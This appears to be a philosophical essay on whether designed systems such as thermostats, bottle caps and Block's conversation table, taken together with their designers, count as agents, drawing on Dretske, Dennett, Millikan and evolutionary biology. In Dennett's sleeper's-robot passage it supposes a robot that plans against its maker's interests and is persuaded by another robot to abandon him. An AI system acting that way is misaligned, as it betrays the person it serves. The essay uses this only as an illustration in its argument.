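Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* uses a bottle cap as a counterexample to a different definition, on which a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. A bottle holds water far better with a cap than without one, so this definition implies that the cap is an optimiser. Filan disagreed, because the cap is just a rigid object designed by an optimiser that wanted the water to stay in the bottle. The causal definition also excludes the cap alone, because the cap will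 not grow if someone puts it on a bottle with a wider neck. But its designers would have made a wider cap for a wider neck, so the cap together with its creation process meets the causal definition. Filan explained the same facts by calling only the designer an optimiser.

A door key is a more complicated case. Suppose a woman takes her key to a kiosk, where a machine traces its outline and cuts a copy. If her lock had been different, her key and the copy would have had a different shape. But the machine would cut the same copy if someone had bricked up the door. The copy's shape would still depend on the lock even though the copy could no longer open anything, so the arrow from the lock to the copy is not terminal, and the copy and the machine together are not an agent. The copy, the machine and the customer together do count as an agent, because she would not order a key to a bricked-up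 door, whatever lock it had. This is true even if she knows nothing about locks and never looks at the shape of her key.

The key shows that the test can distinguish between parts of a creation process, but also how little a product has to do to be part of an agent. One can accept this result, since there is a goal behind every key and bottle cap, and Kenton and colleagues wanted to detect goal-directed behaviour. But almost every artefact passes when combined with its maker, so we learn very little about an artefact from the fact that it passes. A thermostat responds to the temperature and a bottle cap responds to nothing, yet the test counts each as an agent when combined with its maker.

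### How far back the creation process goes

The engineers who designed the thermostat's policy learned much of what they know from teachers, who would have taught them something else if heaters and switches worked differently. The owner sets the dial to about 20 degrees partly because of how human bodies evolved, and might have chosen 15 if our ancestors had adapted to a colder life. The creation process is whatever determined the policy, so it seems to include the teachers, the teachers' teachers and evolution.

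A similar problem arose in the comments on Filan's post. A commenter suggested that a bottle cap, though not an optimiser, is "downstream" from one if the cap makes what the optimiser optimises for much more plentiful. Filan replied that, by this standard, natural selection and the Earth's crust are downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns, since no hotels would exist without either. The commenter then added that the optimiser has to be among the system's causes. This excludes the Earth's crust, which is much older than hotels, but it doesn't limit how far back the causes can go.

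Each time we extend the creation process, we get another composite that passes the test. The thermostat with its engineers passes, and so does the thermostat with its engineers and their teachers. The problem is these additional composites, not the long history itself, which everything has. We could choose between these composites in several ways.

One option is to stop at the smallest process that accounts for the adaptation. Even with the same teaching, the engineers would build a different thermostat for a cooler, so their teachers can be left out. This fits Algorithm 1, which tests each arrow while holding everything else fixed. It also fits a suggestion by Tom Everitt, in the discussion under the post by Kenton and colleagues, to use the name "proper agents" for systems that are agentic in themselves and don't merely inherit their agency. Humans qualify, he wrote, because they can adapt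 to a new environment without evolving again. The engineers would then be a natural place to stop.

But the smallest process depends on which change we consider. The engineers account for the response to a cooler, while the householder accounts for the response to her own wish for a warmer room. A more serious difficulty is that the smallest process doesn't include the thermostat. The engineers would draw up a different design for a cooler whether or not anyone built it, so removing the thermostat leaves all of the adaptation in place. Requiring the process to account for the effect on the room as well would bring back both the thermostat and the heater, since the room would stay cold without the heater. Few people want to call the heater part of the agent.

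One possible rule is that a creation process counts only if it keeps some designs and discards others because of what they do. Engineers testing prototypes would count, as would natural selection, but a landslide that happens to drop a rock into a pipe would not.

The rule needs careful wording. Suppose a stream washes thousands of pebbles into a pipe. Small ones go straight through, and the first one that fits gets stuck. A wider pipe would have ended up with a bigger pebble, so the stream seems to select pebbles by whether they block the pipe. The causal test deals with this case well. If someone fits a bypass so that a blockage no longer affects the flow of water to the house, the stream will still jam the pipe with a pebble of the right size, whereas a plumber chiselling a stone to block the pipe would stop when she heard about the bypass. The pebble's size responds to the pipe, but not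 for the sake of stopping the water, so the arrow is not terminal.

The causal test therefore already achieves much of the rule's purpose. The rule's further requirement is less helpful. Engineers often get a design right the first time by working out what it will do, so a rule that requires actual trial and error excludes them. The rule could include them by also allowing selection by expected consequences, but it would then rely on the idea of someone who expects things and chooses accordingly, which is close to the idea of an agent. The rule also doesn't stop the regress, because evolution selects by consequences more plainly than any engineer does.

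**Treat agency as a matter of degree.** MacDermott and colleagues already allow for this, and other recent work goes further. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which draws mainly on theoretical biology, separates four conditions:

- autonomy, when a system rebuilds the internal constraints that keep it going;
- goal-directedness, when it acts in ways that tend to keep it viable;
- agency, when it changes its dealings with its environment in anticipation of what is coming;
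- open-endedness, when it can remake the standards by which it will stay viable in future.

These conditions only partially order systems, so some systems rank above others, but some pairs can't be ranked. A thermostat does badly on all four conditions.

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, also describe a spectrum from organisms, which generate their goals through their own regulation, to artificial systems, whose organisation serves objectives that someone else specified. One of their examples is *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because warmth usually means oxygen will soon run out. This anticipation is part of how the bacterium works, whereas a thermostat's target of 20 degrees comes from outside. Adding the engineers to the description explains where the target came from but doesn't make it the thermostat's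 own.

Degrees of agency are useful for ranking products. A commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing arms, which would stay on its bottle in far more circumstances than an ordinary cap. But degrees don't help with composites of a product and its designer. A cap designer would respond to a wider neck, a different thread or a fizzier drink as readily as a thermostat designer would respond to a cooler. The two composites would score about the same because nearly all of the score comes from the people in them. A scale also doesn't determine how much history to include before measuring.

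### Accepting that agency depends on a frame

The remaining option is to say that there is no single correct place to stop. Kenton and colleagues call a choice of variables a *frame*, and they accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on it. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency itself depends on a frame. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on an arbitrary choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

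Abel and colleagues illustrate their argument about boundaries with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person holding a stick may use it to feel their way or to push things, so one could reasonably count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, one could draw the boundary of a learning program built on a neural network around the whole network or only around the last few layers, and which policy is best for the program can depend on that choice. Abel and colleagues recognise that some readers will think this condition differs from the others, because choosing a boundary is choosing which system to ask about. That is a good objection in the thermostat's case, because "the thermostat is not an agent" and "the thermostat with its engineers is an agent" are about different systems, so both can be true without agency being relative to anything.

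To show that the source of an action is relative, Abel and colleagues compare a bird flapping its wings with a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball. The bird's movement comes from the bird, but the wall's fall comes from the ball and its operator. They then rely on Kenton and colleagues, whose method can identify sources of action only after someone has chosen the causal variables. Abel and colleagues claim that one plausible choice can reveal an agent where another reveals none. Commenting on the post by Kenton and colleagues, Zachary Kenton had made a weaker guess, that merging variables might change the number of agents but not whether there were any, though he had no results to support this. The thermostat example supports Abel and colleagues, at least if both ways of modelling it are plausible, because there is an agent only when the policy variable stands for the engineers' choice.

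They argue that goals are relative because any behaviour fits some goal. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. Research on inferring goals from behaviour has the same problem in mathematical form. If every outcome is worth zero, no action is better than any other, so any behaviour is consistent with pursuing that "goal". We need a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations, to decide which goals are meaningful.

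This is the weakest of the four arguments against the causal definition, because the causal test relies on more than observed behaviour. If every outcome were worth zero to the engineers, they would build the same thermostat for a heater and for a cooler. They build different ones, which rules out the zero goal. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour without an intervention doesn't determine the goal. They could still point out that the test depends on assuming the engineers break ties consistently, which is itself a choice about how to interpret them.

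Finally, Kenton and colleagues quote the control theorist Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. Whether a rule that maps each input to an action looks adaptive depends on whether any change of output counts or only a change in the rule. They settle this by defining adaptation so that the thermostat's switching on and off doesn't count. For the composite, we must also choose whether to count the difference between two possible products as a change in one system.

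Abel and colleagues call their case purely philosophical. They give no mathematical definition of a reference frame and no rule for choosing one, though they suggest looking for frames that give the best predictions or explanations. Without such a rule, making agency relative to a frame ends the regress only by allowing it to stop anywhere. Speed is also relative to a frame, but physicists can calculate an object's speed in one frame from its speed in another. We have no comparable way to get from "the thermostat is not an agent" in one frame to a verdict on the thermostat and its engineers in another.

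Other researchers don't accept that agency depends on the observer. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that observer-based accounts may give different answers depending on how much agency the observer assumes. It seeks an account in which the agent initiates its own actions and sets its own goals. Horibe and Suzuki likewise separate the large-scale variables that a system produces and uses from those that an observer invents to describe it. Filan, in a later review of his own post, wrote that it expresses a view of agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works. He thought that, ideally, one could tell whether a program was optimising by reading its code. On that view the composite is a poor candidate for an agent, since nobody could tell from inspecting a thermostat how its engineers would have designed it for a cooler.

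### Flint's optimising systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimising system* without separating an agent from what it acts on. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting states toward a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. One example is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders put it back the next day. The optimising system is the whole contents of the chamber, including the builders and the bricks.

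Flint thinks the question of which part does the optimising often has no answer, just as it makes little sense to ask whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting". He applies this to another of Filan's examples, the human liver. A person could not earn money without a liver, but it would be odd to say that the liver is trying to increase their bank balance. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and there may be no further fact about whether the liver is an optimiser. A bottle, its cap and its water don't form an optimising system, because water that gets out does not tend to go back in.

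A cold room with a heater and a thermostat is an optimising system on this definition. It tends toward 20 degrees, and it recovers if someone opens a window for ten minutes. It stops being one when someone swaps the heater for a cooler. But if an engineer lives in the house, she will notice the cold and rewire the thermostat, and the room will return to 20. Including her in the system lets it withstand a disturbance that it otherwise couldn't. Flint similarly compares a ball rolling into a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot that can lift it over obstacles, and he treats the difference as one of degree.

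If the engineers finished their work years ago and live somewhere else, the fact that they would have built a different thermostat for a cooler does nothing to warm the room. Redesign counts only if the designers are part of the system and their new design reaches the room. Flint takes the same position on trees. He writes that natural selection may explain how a tree came to exist, but it isn't what drives this tree to grow, and it isn't in the patch of ground where the tree stands. His definition avoids the regress because it depends on what happens from the starting state onward, not on how that state came about.

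But the definition also covers many things that nobody would call agents, including the ball in the valley. Flint accepts this, since he regards agents as only some of the optimising systems. Kenton and colleagues complain that he leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent and which part is its environment. A later reviewer, posting under Flint's essay, makes the related criticism that agency requires learning as well as optimisation, because an agent can steer many different worlds toward its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. A thermostat that could detect whether it was connected to a heater or a cooler would have a little of this ability. An ordinary thermostat has none, and its engineers can make up for the lack only if they find out about the cooler and come back to change the thermostat.

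## Whose reasons explain what a designed system does

A thermostat's switch closes in the cold because its engineers wanted cold rooms to get warmer. Their wishes help explain what the thermostat does, even though they left years ago and do nothing to warm the room. The causal test builds on Dennett's idea that agents are "moved by reasons", as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* puts it. There is plainly a reason behind the switch, but it could belong to the thermostat, the engineers, or a larger agent that includes them both. Philosophers of mind argued about cases like this long before the causal test, and they disagreed mainly about whether a thing can have a purpose of its own if it got that purpose from something else.

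### What closes the switch and what explains the wiring

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as it cools until it closes an electrical contact. If the room drops below 20 degrees and the heater comes on, the drop in temperature explains why the heater came on at that moment. It doesn't explain why the drop turned on the heater rather than opening the garage door. If someone had wired the contact to the garage door opener instead, the same drop would have opened the door.

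The philosopher Fred Dretske called the drop in temperature a *triggering cause*, and whatever made cold lead to heating a *structuring cause*. For the thermostat, the structuring causes are what the engineers and the installer did. *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004) defines a triggering cause as an earlier event or condition that the effect regularly follows, and a structuring cause as an event that causes a triggering cause to have its effect. In the article's computer example, moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

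After someone swaps the heater for a cooler, cold still triggers the switch, but the structuring causes no longer serve a common purpose. The engineers made the contact close in the cold to warm the room. Someone else installed the cooler, perhaps by mistake. Each had a reason or an excuse, but nobody's reason explains why the room gets colder whenever it is already cold.

### Dretske's argument

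Dretske asked when a thought explains behaviour because of what the thought is about. He answered, in the book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and the essay "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), that the thought's meaning must help to explain how the thought came to have its effect on behaviour. Something can have both a meaning and an effect without meeting this condition. A folded letter wedged under a door holds it open because of its thickness, and would do so whatever its words meant. The steps below set out his argument, with the thermostat as the example.

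1. A system acts for a reason of its own only if an internal state causes its behaviour, and what that state indicates helps to explain why the state causes that behaviour.
2. To explain why a state causes one kind of behaviour and not another is to give a structuring cause.
3. The bent strip indicates that the room is cold, and that is why it controls the heater. But this fact made a difference only through the engineers, who knew what the bending indicated and wanted heat in the cold.
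4. The reason that explains the wiring is therefore the engineers' reason, and the thermostat has none of its own.
5. When an animal learns, the connection between an internal state and a piece of behaviour forms inside the animal, because of what the state indicates and how the behaviour turns out.
6. What the state indicates then explains the behaviour without depending on a designer's reasons, so the reason is the animal's own.

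Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the last two steps with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at things as it explores, and the pellets taste good. A connection forms between the visual state and pecking, partly because the state correlates with red pellets. On Dretske's account, the state now represents a red pellet, and the bird pecks because of something like a belief.

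On this argument, the reason for the thermostat's behavior belongs to its designers alone and the reason for the pecking belongs to the bird alone, so neither reason belongs to a composite agent.

Dretske was just as strict about plants. The scarlet gilia's flowers change colour at the height of summer, and botanists had written that the plant does this "in order to" attract pollinators. Dretske objected, in a passage quoted in Bauer's *Normativity without Artifice* (2007), that the plants would change colour whether or not this attracted any. Kenton and colleagues make a similar complaint about a thermostat on the wall. They would probably add that the plant and natural selection together do adapt, since selection would have favoured something else if the colour had put pollinators off. Dretske found nothing like purpose in the plant, even though the botanists' explanation relied on this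 kind of history.

Dretske's test and the causal test can disagree, because his depends on how a connection formed and the causal test depends on what would change it. A thermostat that can reverse its own rule passes the causal test by itself on the day it leaves the factory. For Dretske, the rule it has that day is still the engineers' work, and the thermostat would first have to be connected to a cooler and learn from it. He told Dennett in a letter that people might build an artefact that acquired meanings of its own, but not one that had them when it was made. Butlin notes with surprise that a later paper by Dretske, from 1993, rules out genuine artificial intelligence altogether, because nothing artificial can be a product of learning.

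### Where the argument is open to attack

In *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* ("understanding meaning as a mark of the mental"), Beckermann challenged Dretske's earlier claim that people can respond to what a symbol means, while machines respond only to the symbol. Beckermann argued that merely having a meaning is not one of a symbol's causal properties, even in people. The distinction between the two kinds of cause gives Dretske part of an answer. The meaning doesn't have to act as a cause when the bird sees a pellet today, as long as it helps to explain how the connection formed last week.

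It is harder to explain why learning should be the only way to get a reason of one's own. Dennett raised this problem in 1991, arguing that evolution or design can also connect an internal state to suitable behaviour. Butlin considers the reply that plants and thermostats would then count as agents, and calls it simple but unsatisfying. It doesn't help here, because whether the thermostat counts is what is in dispute. He thinks one could add that an agent must have some independence from what its designers knew. This is more promising because it identifies what the thermostat lacks, since its response to cold rooms depends entirely on what its engineers already knew.

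Suppose, though, that an engineer doesn't understand metal strips. She tries one contact and the room gets colder, tries the other and the room gets warmer, and keeps the second. The wiring now results from trial and error, much like the bird's pecking. Dretske would have to say that the learning took place in the engineer. This seems right, because she kept that wiring out of a wish for warmth, just as the bird keeps pecking because of its own appetite. But then step 5 requires more than learning. The animal must also have a stake in the outcome, and the argument doesn't explain where that stake comes from. If evolution gave the bird its appetite, then the bird's reason also depends on events before it existed.

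### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett's essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) centres on this dependence. *Intentionality* is the property of being about something, as a belief or a shopping list is. A shopping list has *derived* intentionality, since its marks are about milk and eggs only because of how people use them. *Original* intentionality would not come from anything else. Purposes can likewise be original or derived, and a corkscrew's purpose is derived from the people who make and use it. Dretske, Jerry Fodor and John Searle held versions of the view that human minds have original intentionality and ordinary artefacts have only the derived kind.

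Dennett started with a case where they agreed. An American drinks machine contains a device that enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. The device can't distinguish American quarters from some Panamanian quarter-balboas, which were made from the same metal stock. In America, accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake. If the owner of a drinks franchise in Panama chooses the device because it accepts quarter-balboas, accepting them is correct from the first coin, although nothing inside the device has changed. If it reached Panama by accident, the first coin it accepts means nothing, and the device gets a new purpose only when somebody sees that it is useful.

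The same goes for the thermostat. It fails to do its job if someone installs the cooler by mistake, but works perfectly in the same cold room if a landlord installs the cooler to freeze out a tenant. The engineers' reasons explain why the contact closes in the cold, while the landlord's reason explains why he connected it to a cooler. The source of a derived purpose can therefore change without any change in the product or its designers.

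### The sleeper's robot

The disagreement began when Dennett imagined a cleverer artefact. In his example, you want to see the year 2401, so you have yourself put into hibernation in a capsule. Someone might build a freeway through any fixed site, so you build a giant robot to carry the capsule around. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and sometimes make deals with other people's robots. Because you are asleep, it has to make its own plans, and some may go against your interests. Another robot might persuade it to give up your survival for some other cause.

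Dennett argued against the view that the robot's planning and deciding are only borrowed from the sleeper by applying the same reasoning to people. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described organisms as machines that preserve their genes, and if that is right, people are related to natural selection much as the robot is to the sleeper. If the robot has no purposes of its own because it got them from its maker, then people have none either. Since people clearly do have purposes of their own, a derived purpose can still be a system's own.

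Dennett saw an obvious difference between the two cases, since the robot has an engineer with a plan and evolution has none. He answered that there can be reasons that nobody represents. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. There is a good reason to do this, since the other chicks would compete for food, but the cuckoo presumably has no idea of it, and nobody designed the behaviour with that reason in mind. The reason still explains why the behaviour spread, because cuckoos that did this left more offspring. Dennett called such reasons *free-floating rationales*. In his view they came first, and evolution only later produced creatures that can represent their reasons to themselves.

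A defender of Dretske could accept these unrepresented reasons and still object that this leaves open whose reasons they are. A thermostat's reasons can belong to the engineers who built it, but a person shaped by natural selection has no designer, so her purposes are hers by default. This reply explains why people have purposes and thermostats don't, but it gives a strange result for robots. If a robot exactly like the sleeper's had evolved on another planet, it would have purposes of its own, while the sleeper's robot would have none, even though both would plan, bargain and change their minds in the same way. It is hard to see why having a designer should make that difference.

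Dennett's argument therefore supports treating the robot alone as an agent. It gives much weaker support for treating the thermostat as one, because the thermostat has a purpose on his view but can do almost nothing with it. The argument doesn't support treating either system and its maker as a single agent. If getting a purpose from a maker made the two into one agent, each of us would be a single agent together with natural selection. The sleeper's robot raises another problem for the composite because it might abandon the sleeper, and an agent that includes both would then be betraying part of itself.

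One difficulty for Dennett's view is that if purposes come from selection and use, there may be no further fact about what a thing is for when these leave the matter open. Dennett imagined someone who sets out to make a pocket watch but produces a useless watch that is a superb paperweight, and he denied that the maker's intention settles what the object is. So on his view, there may sometimes be no exact answer to whose reason explains a product, even for someone who knows everything about how people made and used it.

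### Functions that come from history

Ruth Millikan, whom Dennett counted as an ally, was more specific about the role of history. Her book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) is one of the main sources for the view that a thing's function depends on how it was selected. On Bauer's description of this kind of view, an item's function is the effect that explains why items of that type exist or persist in a population. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound. Animals have hearts today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is the function and the sound is a side effect.

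Taking history into account separates functions from accidents in this way, and it also leaves room for failure. A male alligator dances in the water to court a female, and courtship is the dance's function even if no female responds. The dance has that function because of the alligator's ancestors, regardless of how any one dance turns out. If its function were just whatever it achieved, an unsuccessful dance would have no function.

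The cybernetic definition left it unclear whether the thermostat keeps its purpose after the swap. On a historical account, it does. Factories kept making thermostats of this kind because earlier ones kept rooms warm, so this one still has that function while it chills the room. New inventions are harder to explain on this account. Bauer mentions the apparatus that Samuel Langley built to launch his early flying machine, which could never have given the machine enough lift. No past success explains why that apparatus existed. It was for launching because Langley meant it to be, so a first model seems to need its designer's purpose, even if later copies can get theirs from earlier successes.

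Some philosophers doubt that selection can provide a standard at all. Bauer quotes William James, who wrote in 1890 that survival becomes a goal only when some intelligence looks on and treats it as one. Otherwise some lines of animals continue, others end, and nothing has gone wrong. Bauer similarly notes that the Moon's gravity explains the tides and its magnetic field does not, but nobody concludes that the gravity is *for* making tides. According to Bauer, Millikan avoids arguing about the everyday idea of purpose and offers a theoretical definition that is useful in science. Kenton and colleagues could defend their definition of an agent in the same way, but this would leave open whether their composite is one agent in the everyday sense.

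Even if we fully accept Millikan's account, it does not follow that the thermostat is an agent. Butlin points out that a heart can perform its function well or badly, yet it is not an agent. But the account does assign the function to the thermostat alone, not to the thermostat plus its history. Similarly, a central bank is not part of the banknotes it issues, even though they are genuine only because the bank issued them and a perfect copy made by someone else would be a forgery.

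### A machine that converses from a table

A thermostat does so little that one can deny that it has reasons without giving up much. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation as well as a person can, but he argued that it has no intelligence. To build it, a large team of programmers lists every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one side's remarks all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

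When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one of those and types the fourth. It repeats this until the hour is up.

Nobody could build this in practice. Block supposed, arbitrarily, that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. This gives 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking the idea that intelligence *is* the capacity to give sensible replies, and a single possible counterexample is enough to refute that idea.

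Block wrote of the machine, "All the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers." If it makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun in that conversation, and a colleague might call that programmer clever. Block compared the machine to a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies without any intelligence of its own. But the person at the other end of a radio hears the questions, whereas the programmers don't hear them and affect the conversation only through what they stored beforehand, just as the thermostat's engineers affect the room only through the rule they built.

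Block denied that this would make every designed machine unintelligent. If people built a machine that could learn and solve problems, he argued, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own even if she owes most of it to her parents' efforts. On his view, a machine's intelligence depends on how it produces its replies. He added in a footnote that a machine identical to his unintelligent one, but created by cosmic accident, would be just as unintelligent, although it would have no programmers whose intelligence it could exhibit.

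This footnote separates two claims. The first is that the machine is unintelligent because it processes information crudely. This would be true whatever its history, so having a maker is not what makes it unintelligent. The second, which does depend on history, is that the intelligence in the machine's replies belongs to the programmers because they thought of the replies.

In *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, a reply to Block, Ben-Yami (2005) disputes even the first claim. He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that this shows in how it uses language, not in its internal workings. He compares the machine to a suitor who recites love poetry that another man whispers to him. In this comparison, the poetry still comes from the man who whispers it.

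### What the different views make of Block's machine

Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes fits the machine. The question is the triggering cause of the reply, and the programmers' judgement that the reply makes sense is the structuring cause. The reason for the pun is therefore Jones's, and only the designers have reasons for the machine's replies.

On Millikan's account, the stored sentences could have a function, because the programmers kept them for making good replies. The accidental copy would have no functions, because nobody selected anything in it. Yet Block considers the two machines equally unintelligent. So selection history may determine what the machine is for, and that function belongs only to the machine. But on Block's view, selection history doesn't determine whether the machine thinks, and only the programmers do any thinking.

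Dennett's view is less obvious, because he thought that a derived purpose could be a machine's own. Block reports that Dennett objected to the example at a conference in 1978. Dennett proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without the search for a reply growing explosively as the conversation gets longer. Looking everything up in a gigantic table would not meet this condition. A machine that met it could be intelligent by itself, whoever built it. Block answered that this concedes his main point, since the condition is about what happens inside the machine.

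The causal test counts the programmers and the machine together as an agent, assuming the programmers chose the replies for their effects. If people had found puns offensive, they would have stored different replies. The machine by itself, with a finished table, fails the test because it would still make puns. These are the same two results as in the thermostat case, and they leave the same doubt about the composite.

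### When one party thinks and another acts

One argument for the composite comes from Dretske's own conditions for agency. He wrote that an agent must be more than "a thinker and a doer", because the thinking has to explain the doing. In Block's example, the programmers think and the machine acts. Block insists that the machine is the one responding, even in a version where the programmers keep adding new conversations while it talks, since they never see the questions. The programmers' thinking still explains what the machine does, so together they seem to meet Dretske's conditions. The same is true of the thermostat and its engineers.

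But the conditions were meant for something that we already take to be a single thing. If we apply them to any pair, they count too many pairs as single agents. If a woman writes a shopping list and her neighbour buys what is on it, her thinking explains much of what he does, but they are still two people. Block's example of a chess cheat is an even stronger counterexample. Jones plays two grandmasters at the same time, playing white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. His play is brilliant, and the grandmasters' thinking explains every move. If this were enough to unite them, Jones and the two grandmasters would be a single player competing against himself.

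A person's thinking can also explain what a mere tool does. When a poacher's snare catches a rabbit while the poacher is asleep, his thinking explains what the snare does, but we say that he caught the rabbit, not that he and the snare did.

A defender of the composite could reply that some thinkers and doers do make up one agent, such as the parts of a person's brain that plan a movement and the parts that carry it out. They do, but not merely because the planning explains the movement. If that were enough, the woman and her neighbour would also be one agent, so something else must unite the parts of a person. Similarly, a girl may owe her parents most of her reasons for what she believes, including the ones she uses to argue with them, and still be a separate agent.

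## Reflexes, instincts and habits

People contain parts that are as rigid as a thermostat. When someone touches a hot pan, a signal runs to the spinal cord and back, and the hand jerks away before the brain has time to decide anything. This usually prevents a worse burn. The hand also jerks away when a barbed fish hook catches it, even though this drives the barb deeper.

Ryan Carey questioned how Kenton and colleagues divide a system into ordinary variables and mechanisms. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy at all, and whether an ant that joins a fight is acting on some inner representation of wanting to protect its queen. If it is, he asked how accurate the ant's beliefs about the battle have to be. Tom Everitt replied that a different evolutionary history would have given humans different reflexes, so a reflex "reflects an agentic decision by evolution". He compared this to a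 thermostat and its designers, and gave the same answer about the ant.

In a world where most painful things had barbs, people who held still when hurt would have lost fewer fingers and probably raised more children. The reflex together with its evolution therefore passes the causal test, just as the thermostat does together with its engineers. But someone can tell the engineers about a cooler before they build anything, whereas evolution changes a reflex only after many animals have used the old one and some have left fewer offspring because of it. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because a few words can change their behavior, which isn't true of evolution.

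### Treating natural selection as an agent

Biologists often talk about evolved things as if they had aims, and the philosopher Samir Okasha tries to work out when this is justified in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to Wilson's review of the book, Okasha separates two ways of talking. One treats an evolved organism as the agent, so that a cactus has the goal of surviving and its spines are a strategy for keeping animals from eating it. The other treats natural selection itself as the agent, as if it had chosen the spines. Okasha thinks the first is often well grounded, even though a cactus has no mind, but that the second often goes too far and causes confusion.

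Everitt's remark treats natural selection as the agent, so Okasha's warning applies to it. Okasha also concluded that no theory guarantees that natural selection maximises *fitness*, an organism's success in surviving and reproducing. This matters for the causal test because Kenton and colleagues' proof assumes that an agent always finds its best policy. Okasha's distinction also leaves no obvious place for a composite agent, since the agent is either the cactus or natural selection, not both together.

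Okasha treats an organism as an agent only if it has what he calls *unity of purpose*. Roughly, its traits must have evolved because they serve one overall goal, the organism's fitness. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) make the male organs sterile. This helps those genes spread, so Okasha counts sterility as a goal of the genes and not of the plant.

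Carey's fighting ants can raise the same problem. Some red fire ant workers behead queens of their own species that lack a gene variant the workers carry, probably recognising them by smell. One could say that the gene is eliminating its rival or that the worker is attacking a queen. Wilson doubts that the facts require us to choose between these descriptions. He points out that human agents tolerate a good deal of inner conflict, so unity of purpose must come in degrees. A person combined with natural selection would have very little of it. Someone who uses contraception is working against what natural selection favours, and it would be odd to describe this as a conflict within a single agent.

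### Whether calling it agency explains anything

Some biologists and philosophers hold that every organism, with or without a nervous system, has a capacity for self-determined, goal-directed activity that neither its mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, argue that this idea is unsound and has produced no experimental research. In their view, goal-directed behaviour needs to be explained and doesn't itself explain anything. They attribute it to feedback mechanisms that evolved through natural selection. DiFrisco and Gawne make an exception for human thought because people can set themselves new and arbitrary goals.

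Their criticism applies well to the spinal reflex. A physiologist can trace the nerves that make the hand jerk, and an evolutionary biologist can explain why quick withdrawal helped our ancestors. Adding that the reflex and its evolution form an agent doesn't let us predict anything new about the hand.

Bourrat and Barron (2026) offer a partial reply in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*. They argue that explaining something by its goal can be shorter than describing every step and can suggest hypotheses about how it works, though it risks leaving things out. This defends goals as a convenience, and DiFrisco and Gawne could accept much of it, since a description can be convenient without identifying a further cause.

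*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* concedes that more of an organism's behaviour is not agency, in order to defend the claim that the rest is. It writes behaviour as B = f(Γ), where Γ is everything the organism senses and f is the rule that turns this into behaviour. Where natural selection has shaped f, it has in effect fixed in advance what the organism will do, and the organism causes its own behaviour no more than a robot lawnmower does. Agency begins when selection has not settled what to do, for example because the organism's surroundings are unlike any its ancestors met or because its inherited goals conflict, and the organism has to deliberate and decide for itself. By this standard, the person with the hook in their hand shows no agency in jerking the hand away but may show some in working out how to remove the hook.

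*Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* argues against attributing an organism's agency to anything else. It draws on the historian Jessica Riskin, who described a long conflict between people who credited the activity of living things to a divine engineer and people who credited it to their mechanical parts. Neither side credited the organism itself. Everitt's answer about reflexes gives natural selection the divine engineer's role. The answer can still be right about reflexes, because they run the same way whatever they achieve. It would be wrong about an animal that can change what it does, so the question is which animals can.

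### Proper agents and Dennett's four kinds of creature

Everitt used the term "proper agents" only for systems that don't merely inherit their agency, which excludes reflexes. He thought an ant probably wouldn't quite be one either, though a human would. He called his thoughts on the idea half-developed and didn't define the term.

His reason for including humans, that they can adapt without evolving again, suggests a test for adaptation in use. The test keeps the creation process as it was, puts the existing system in a world where its actions have different effects, and checks whether its policy changes. Being a proper agent can't require owing nothing to the creation process, since people got their ability to learn from evolution. They would still pass the test, as would a thermostat that could reverse its own rule, even though its engineers gave it that ability. A system won't pass for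 every change, however. A person in a cold country learns to wear a coat, but years of fishing won't change the spinal reflex to pull away from a barbed hook.

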